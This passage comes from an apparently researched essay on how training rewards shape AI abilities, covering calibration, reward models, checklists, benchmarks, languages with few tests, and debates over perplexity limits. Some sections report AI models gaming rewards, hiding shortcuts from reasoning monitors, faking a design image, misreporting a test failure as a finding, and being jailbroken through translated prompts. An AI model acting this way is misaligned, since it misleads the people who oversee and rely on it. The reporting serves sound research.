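| Total calibration error | 0.311 | 0.248 | 0.435 | 0.372 |
| Overconfidence | 0.312 | 0.362 | 0.426 | 0.363 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 80% | 75% | 61% | 53% |

Ma and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes calibration worse, but the results in their table are mixed. Total calibration error fell on both measures, and overconfidence rose on only one. Under the formula they print, overconfidence is one part of total error and cannot exceed it, yet in the table it sometimes does. They may have averaged overconfidence over the overconfident answers alone, which would let overconfidence and total error move in opposite directions.

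The last row is better evidence of harm, because calibration error can fall simply because the model is right more often, even if its stated confidence is unchanged. The last row shows how well confidence helps a user tell right answers from wrong ones, which got worse by both measures. After training, stated confidence was hardly better than chance for this purpose. This supports the view in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) that rewarding correctness does not produce calibration and that developers have to train for it.

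Adding calibration to the reward reduces the error in a model's stated confidence, but it can lower accuracy. One existing method, which combines both goals in a single reward, reduced that error to 0.139, but the model solved 33 percent of the problems from one competition instead of 40 percent. Ma and colleagues used two rewards, one that adjusts only the part of the output containing the reasoning and answer, and another that adjusts only the part stating the confidence. The error fell to 0.128, and the model got 60.8 percent of the answers right. This resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to give competing tasks to different workers, although here a single model does both.

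### Better conversation without a reward for it

The strongest evidence against general neglect comes from *Where and What to Reward?* by Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026). They used reinforcement learning to train copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 questions each. The copies differed in which questions they practised on and in whether an answer check or a reward model scored their answers. The conversation score below is the share of comparisons in which a judge model preferred the copy's answer to a reference answer, adjusted for length.

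| Training questions | Reward | Maths | Code | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Maths | Answer check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Maths | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Varied web questions | Answer check | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Varied web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Training on maths alone raised the conversation score from 4.3 to 29.9. Part of this gain is probably due to the low starting point, since a raw model first has to learn to give complete answers. Still, such a gain would not be expected if rewarded tasks simply crowded out the others. Training on chat, with a reward model and no correct solutions, also improved maths about as much as training on maths did.

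Other studies found similar transfer. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) trained Command R7B only to follow instructions, and the model's score on one maths test rose by 2.0 to 2.6 points. *Learning What to Change* (2026) trained a larger and newer model, Qwen3.8-27B, on a checked teaching task. The model's answers became much shorter, but it did not get worse on eight other tests, including two of instruction following.

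One possible reason is that this kind of training mostly draws out abilities a model already has. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) reviews several studies that found training makes a model's first answer more reliable without letting it solve many new problems, but also one that reported longer training does expand what it can solve. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) cites a result in which random or incorrect rewards improved an older Qwen maths model, with less consistent benefits for other model families. Most of the studies here use Qwen models, so some of the gains may come from training in general rather than from the particular reward.

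### Missing reward or missing practice

Training a model only on maths improved its conversation, but to only about half the level that chat training reached. The shortfall could come from the lack of reward for chat or from a lack of practice, since the model never answered a chat question during training.

Yin and colleagues' experiment partly separates the effect of the reward from the effect of practice. The copy trained on chat with a reward model scored 31.3 points higher in conversation than the copy trained on maths with an answer check. Replacing the answer check with the reward model on the same maths questions added 4.4 points, and then switching the questions from maths to chat added the other 26.9. On the varied web questions, the same change of reward added 12.7 points, so the reward seems to matter more when good answers can differ in more than their final line. The experiment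 cannot fully divide the gap between reward and practice, because that would also require training on chat with an answer check, and chat questions have no correct answer to check against.

When the researchers further trained the chat-trained copy on maths with an answer check, its score fell from 61.2 to 52.2 on one conversation test but rose from 79.4 to 80.2 on another, so this is only weak evidence of harm. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) tested the reverse order. Adding reward-model training after training on verifiable rewards improved conversation, but the result still fell short of reward-model training alone.

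Other studies report large losses but do not separate the effect of reward from the effect of practice. *Vero* (2026) trained a model to reason about images. When the training included no open-ended questions, the model's score for describing images and following instructions fell from 64.8 to 26.8, because it gave terse answers to everything. Adding instructions about answer format raised the score to 47.7, so over half of the loss came from how the model presented its answers. Adding description and instruction-following tasks to the training, scored by a judge model, raised it to 70.6. Those tasks provided both practice and reward, so their effect cannot be credited to either one alone.

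In *HARPO*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B either to stay faithful to a source text or to write well. With a reward only for faithfulness, the share of summaries containing unsupported claims fell from 7.3 to 0.7 percent, but the creative writing score fell from 17.0 to 9.7. With a reward only for writing, the writing score rose to 43.4, but the share of summaries with unsupported claims rose to 24.3 percent. These declines may not mean that the two tasks compete, because the first model trained only on summaries and factual questions and the second only on creative writing. The researchers also ran each experiment only once.

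Shi and colleagues' remedy has the same ambiguity, since it added unanswerable problems and a reward for declining them at the same time. Training on those problems without the new reward could not have helped, because every response to them would have scored zero, and a model learns nothing when all its answers score the same.

### Checklists as rewards

Developers can also try to measure what they previously could not. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a strong model write a checklist of 7 to 20 items for each medical or scientific question. A second model then used the checklist to score the answers of the model being trained.

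In one example, a patient's blood is dangerously acidic, and the question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units, but doctors should start with about 150 because correcting the problem too fast is risky. The checklist has two essential items (using the formula and recommending the safe dose), three important ones, one optional one, and one about avoiding a common mistake. One version of the method gives each essential item a weight of 1.0, each important item 0.7, the optional item 0.3, and the item about the mistake 0.9, for a total of 5.3 points. The reward is the share of these points that the answer earns.

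This version can reward a dangerous answer. A model that applied the formula to the right patient data but recommended all 780 units at once would earn 1.7 points, 32 percent of the maximum. In the version that worked best overall, the judge reads the whole checklist and gives a single grade, so it can mark such an answer down more heavily.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with several rewards and tested it on 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, a test with criteria written by physicians.

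| Reward during training | Test score |
|---|---|
| Judge's grade, with no other help | 23.9% |
| Judge's grade, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Checklist that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Checklist that a model wrote with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Checklist written by people | 34.8% |

Giving the judge a good reference answer helped almost as much as giving it a checklist written without one, and combining the two worked best. Checklists written for each question did better than a fixed list of general criteria, such as whether an answer is concise and correct. Someone still has to supply the reference answers, which is difficult for questions where experts disagree or results take years.

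HealthBench may overstate the method's benefit, because it also uses checklists and the same judge model scored both the training and the test. But the method also raised scores on a multiple-choice science test with fixed answers, by up to 7 percent relative to training on the judge's grade alone. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, cites a study in which combining automatic checks for closed problems with checklists for open ones worked better than using either alone.

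### When the judge becomes the target

A judge model's mistakes become part of the reward. Song's survey lists three common biases of judge models, which tend to favour answers from their own model family, longer answers, and whichever answer they see first. Developers can reduce these biases by using judges from other families, adjusting for length, and swapping the order of the answers.

A model can exploit weaknesses in the reward it is trained on. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton trained models against one reward model and used a larger one to stand in for human judgement. As training continued, the score from the reward model used in training kept rising, while the score from the larger one rose and then fell.

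When Yu and colleagues rewarded only writing, the model's answers grew longer throughout training, a familiar sign of the same problem. They then combined the two goals by giving the writing reward only to answers that the judge considered free of unsupported claims. This resembles the Tanzanian scheme in which clinics had to meet a minimum standard before they could earn fees. Compared with averaging the two rewards, this method reduced the share of summaries with unsupported claims from 3.7 to 1.1 percent but made creative writing slightly worse.

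But the judge that gave the reward also measured those shares. When tested against human annotations, it missed 39 percent of the summaries with unsupported claims. A model could therefore have improved its score partly by making the kinds of errors the judge misses.

Developers can also train the model that judges the work. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B to solve programming problems and another to audit the solutions, and adjusted the rewards for both during training. This reduced the rate of confidently wrong solutions by up to 52 percent. When they trained the solver without an auditor, it gave up on nearly every problem.

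Their theory explains why larger penalties are not enough. In it, the solver gains something by giving a persuasive but wrong answer, and the auditor earns a reward for catching it but pays a cost for every audit. Neither gains by changing its behaviour when the solver is honest with probability:

(reward for a catch − cost of an audit) / (reward for a catch + cost of a false alarm)

If a catch earns 1 and the two costs are 0.2 each, the solver is honest 67 percent of the time. Increasing the solver's penalty does not change this rate. A larger penalty makes cheating less attractive at first, but the auditor then finds fewer errors, so it audits less until cheating is worthwhile again. Agarwal and colleagues adjust the rewards during training because fixed rewards do not reliably keep both models behaving well.

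Penalties can also hide a problem from developers. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check it for shortcuts, which are ways to score well without doing the task properly. In October 2026 Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally reached a model's written reasoning during training. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had reported the same pattern in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). When they penalized a model for reasoning openly about cheating on coding tasks, it learned to hide its intentions and often still cheated. In both cases, as Goodhart's law would predict, the reasoning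 became a less reliable sign of shortcuts once it affected the reward.

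## AI systems in use: strong where checked, weaker elsewhere?

Training experiments can isolate the effect of a reward, but mostly in small models. Companies reveal little about the rewards used to train their products, so tests of finished systems can show where those systems are weak but seldom why. Leading models do worse on work graded by hand than their benchmark scores suggest. They also do worse in languages for which researchers have few tests, but a lack of rewards in training is only one possible cause of either weakness.

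### Benchmark scores and hand-graded work

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks, usually ones that a program can grade. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on it. Epoch also gives models tasks from its own staff's work and grades the results by hand against the standard it expects of an employee. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent on these tasks in November 2026, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

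In an earlier round, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*) found that models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended tasks that need judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text, so 22 percent of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

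The October round had only 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, so a model that failed one task completely instead of fully succeeding would score nine points lower. Epoch also drops tasks that models have mastered, which makes it less surprising that no model met the standard on the remaining tasks. For example, it removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try.

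A larger gap appears in freelance work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results from the Remote Labor Index, which gives models real commissions in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. People judge whether a paying client would accept the result. Claude Fable 5, an earlier version of Fable 5.2, succeeded on 15.8 percent of projects. That is low, but less than a year earlier the best model had succeeded on only 2.5 percent.

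The Center also tried to replace the human judges with an AI agent. It tuned the agent so that its average acceptance rate for four older models matched the human rate of 3.3 percent, and then applied it to two newer ones. The agent accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8 percent of Claude Opus 4.8's, while people accepted 6.3 and 8.3 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom design, although its 3D model was malformed. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and AI agents are still poor at operating 3D software. The agent ranked the models almost correctly, so it can track relative progress, but a developer who relied on its scores would greatly overestimate how much work clients would accept.

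Benchmark makers also choose which fields to test. The commercial research firm SemiAnalysis built a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, finance and law. It left out sectors such as government and real estate to focus on the fields where it expects the best models to matter most (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*). That choice is defensible for measuring progress, but if developers train their models to do well on such benchmarks, any improvement in the omitted fields will be a side effect.

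### Right once and right every time

Most benchmarks report how often a model is right on a single try. People who rely on a model every day also need it to stay right when they ask again or word the question differently. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measures both kinds of stability, by repeating the same prompt and by varying only its irrelevant details.

A model that scores high on a single try may be much less likely to succeed every time. If it has an independent 97 percent chance of being right on each try, it will get five in a row right only 86 percent of the time. A careful person would also lose points if scored this way. If the errors always fell on the same few questions, repetition would not lower the score. A large drop therefore suggests that some of the model's errors vary from one try to the next, which makes them harder for users to anticipate.

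### Whether the weak tasks are simply harder

Models may do badly on open-ended work because it is harder, whether or not anyone can check it. A lack of automatic checks cannot explain every weakness, since models are also uneven across fields that are easy to check. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167.

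Other evidence counts against the simplest version of the explanation, that work is harder for models when it takes people longer. On the Remote Labor Index, models were no less successful on projects that had taken professionals longer. The Center for AI Safety reports that models finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly. The difficulty of Epoch's tasks also cannot alone explain the gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, since both models did the same work. Unless the gap is due to chance, the work draws on abilities that the index largely misses. Even so, this would not show that the models lacked those abilities because nobody rewarded them.

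Difficulty and poor measurement can also have the same cause. An agent that cannot operate 3D software will do bad design work and judge other agents' designs badly, which makes it harder to train a better designer. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need either tasks of similar difficulty that differ in how easily a program can check them, or a company that changed only the reward and published the results.

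### Languages with little evaluation data

Less-tested languages are the closest parallel in AI to badly measured places. A health question can be just as urgent in Kurdish as in English, but developers have far fewer tests and reviewers for Kurdish.

The gap begins with the models that provide the reward. *M-RewardBench* (2025), by Srishti Gureja and colleagues, tested whether reward models could pick the better of two answers in 23 languages. The models did significantly worse outside English, and their preferences for the same pair of answers could change substantially between languages. They did better with higher-quality translations and in languages with more data.

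Errors in a reward model slow learning, as any noise in a reward does. If a reward model picks the better answer 90 percent of the time in English but only 75 percent of the time in another language, the average difference in reward between good and bad answers is 0.8 in English and 0.5 in the other language. The model being trained therefore learns less about which answers are good in that language from the same amount of training.

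The gap has been much larger in safety training. In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues translated harmful requests for GPT-4 into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to at least one translation of 79 percent of the requests, compared with less than 1 percent of the English originals. GPT-4 is an old model, so these figures do not describe current systems. But in a 2025 review of nearly 300 papers on language model safety, Yong and colleagues found that the gap between research on English and on other languages was growing, and that even widely spoken languages received little attention.

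Translating English tests is a cheap way to fill the gap, but translated tests often measure the wrong thing. Shivalika Singh and colleagues found that 28 percent of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, require culturally specific knowledge, mostly of Western countries. In *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025), Minghao Wu and colleagues compared benchmark scores with people's judgements of the models. The correlation was 0.70 to 0.85 for science and mathematics but only 0.11 to 0.30 for some question-answering tests. A test written for local users had a correlation of 0.68 with their judgements, compared with 0.47 for a translated one. At least with the tests available, a good score in mathematics is therefore a better guide to how useful people find a model than a good score in ordinary question answering.

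Still, neglect is not inevitable. On professional translations of MMLU, a multiple-choice test, OpenAI's GPT-4o got about 62 percent of questions right in Yoruba, a major language of Nigeria. In August 2025, GPT-5 got about 81 percent right in Yoruba and 91 percent in Spanish. The gain in Yoruba is large, but it does not show whether Yoruba speakers now get good advice.

Advice matters most to people who cannot easily check it. Roya Pakzad, who studies technology and human rights, reported in 2026 on tests comparing chatbots' answers to refugees' questions in English with their answers in Arabic, Farsi, Kurdish and Pashto. Human reviewers found the answers worse outside English, especially in Kurdish and Pashto. A model used to judge the answers understated the difference, so a developer who relied on it would have had less reason to improve the answers in those languages.

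The cause is hard to establish because languages with few tests also tend to have little text to train on. Records of aid present the same problem, since places with few surveys also tend to be dangerous and expensive to reach. *AfroBench* (2025), which covers 64 African languages, found that models did better in languages with more text available. More tests would show which languages models handle poorly, but would not by themselves supply more text for training.

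### A hospital algorithm that used cost as a proxy for illness

The best-documented case of an algorithm misdirecting help despite accurate measurements comes from American health care. Many hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra nursing time and appointments. One widely used algorithm chose candidates by predicting the cost of each patient's care over the coming year, and patients in the top 3 percent qualified automatically.

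Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined this algorithm at a large teaching hospital in 2019. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care, so they had to be sicker to get the same score. At the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients. If equally sick patients had been equally likely to qualify, the Black share of those enrolled would have risen from 18 to 47 percent.

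As in Baker's model, better records would not have helped, because cost was a biased proxy for need. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84 percent. Recorded illness is also an imperfect measure, since patients who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed diseases. Even the corrected score could therefore understate the needs of people with poor access to care.

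Since May 2025, American hospitals that receive federal money have had to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use traits such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. A hospital that searched only for race among the inputs would have missed the 2019 algorithm, which did not use race. Another rule, in force since January 2025, requires suppliers of certified health records software to disclose how their predictive tools work. In December 2025 the government proposed to drop that requirement.

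Kidney transplants are a rare case in which officials changed a measure while patients' needs stayed the same. Laboratories had long used a formula that assumed Black patients had better kidney function, which delayed their entry to the waiting list. In 2023 the national transplant network ordered hospitals to recalculate waiting times without that adjustment. By early 2024, more than 14,000 Black patients had received credit for extra waiting time, about two years on average.

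### What aid agencies use AI for

Humanitarian agencies mostly use AI to help staff answer questions, train teachers and analyse images, not to decide who gets aid. The International Rescue Committee, a large relief charity, runs Signpost, an information service for people in crises. *I'm a humanitarian leader who's all in on AI. Here's why* (Annan, 2026) describes a six-month test of Signpost's AI assistant in Greece, Italy, El Salvador and Kenya. Staff judged whether each answer was safe, focused on the client's needs and sensitive to trauma. The share that passed rose from 52 to 77 percent, and staff worked about 70 percent faster. Because nearly a quarter of answers still failed, a person reviewed every answer, and the most sensitive questions never went to the model.

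An average pass rate can hide poor performance in one language. If 90 percent of questions are in languages where 80 percent of answers pass, and the rest are in a language where only half do, the overall rate is still 77 percent. This matters for a service that must work in dozens of languages, including some that are rare in training data. According to the International Rescue Committee, Signpost has since tested newer AI agents in eight countries, and some of these agents deal directly with users.

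The charity also reaches places that many evaluators avoid. Its chatbot for teachers, aprendIA, works through ordinary messaging apps in Borno, Adamawa and Yobe in north-eastern Nigeria. It had grown from about 400 users to 4,700, and the charity expected more than 22,000 by the end of 2026. Annan expects it to reach nearly a million children by then, at about $0.20 per child. That is roughly 45 children per teacher, so the figure probably counts all the pupils in participating teachers' classes. These figures show that an AI tool can spread in a conflict area, but they don't measure whether the children learned more.

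In a planned project in Somalia, the charity wants to use AI and satellite images to find children whom the census missed, so that vaccinators can reach them. Annan projects that this could find 10 to 20 percent more children and cut the cost per child by 25 percent. The pilots are due to start in early 2027. To measure how many children the system misses, teams would also have to visit some of the places where it predicts none. The polio programme in Borno did a similar check when security personnel visited settlements that analysts had marked as abandoned.

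UN agencies have a similar mix of tools. Geo News' *Humanitarians look to put the AI in aid* (2026) describes an assistant for lawyers who represent refugees, phone data that show where people are fleeing, and satellite analysis of damaged buildings. The World Food Programme is also preparing remote-controlled trucks, with field tests in Uganda planned for 2028. The trucks could deliver food to people who now get none because their areas are too dangerous for drivers, which better data alone cannot do.

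None of these tools sets a district's budget or selects households, though Togo's phone-based cash programme did select recipients. Since 2021, the International Rescue Committee has used flood predictions to trigger cash payments to at-risk households in Nigeria. The predictions combine local knowledge with weather and satellite data, and the charity is exploring whether AI could improve them. The evidence on these tools so far consists mainly of staff ratings, user numbers and projections. A fair test in hard-to-reach areas would compare who received help, and how they fared, with and without the tool.

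### The dispute over a single yardstick

In late 2026 leading AI companies were considering limits on overall progress in AI, so they began to argue about how to measure it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who also lead OpenAI, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and suggested perplexity as the measure.

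A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, and its perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Lower is better for both. A model that always gives the right piece a 50 percent chance has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, while one that always gives it a 25 percent chance has a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4.

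Developers measure loss after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Loss has stayed useful while many benchmarks have become too easy, and it can also reveal changes in the pace of progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models tested on text from the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that.

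Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Developers can change the number through the way they train or test a model. And a limit on loss would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives some of the figures in Kaplan's reply:

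| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 scores 12 points higher on the index. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 came from reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning works best where rewards are reliable, so a limit on loss could give companies another reason to focus on tasks that a program can check.

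Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress a limit on perplexity would not prevent. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about half as fast as the capability of the best models. The estimate was similar whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code or on web text. If it also holds for the leading companies' models, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, and it might slow progress less than that because companies would put more effort into other ways of improving capability.

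Perplexity is also easy to game. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Suppose one piece of text in 200 contains a Z, and the model gives each of these a probability of about two in a billion, which gives a loss of 20 on each. This would raise the average loss by about 0.1, as much as OpenAI's models improved in four and a half years at the earlier pace, so the model would look years behind despite being just as useful.

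The two companies disagree less than this suggests. Pachocki proposed limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and acknowledged that perplexity doesn't capture progress made after pretraining and is hard to compare between companies. Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. Larsen and colleagues would accept a perplexity limit as one part of a wider system, and consider it harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case.

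Kaplan would track several things, including general capability, how much AI speeds up AI research, and how well models can evade monitoring. The last may be the hardest to measure, because a model good at evading monitoring could hide that ability during a test.
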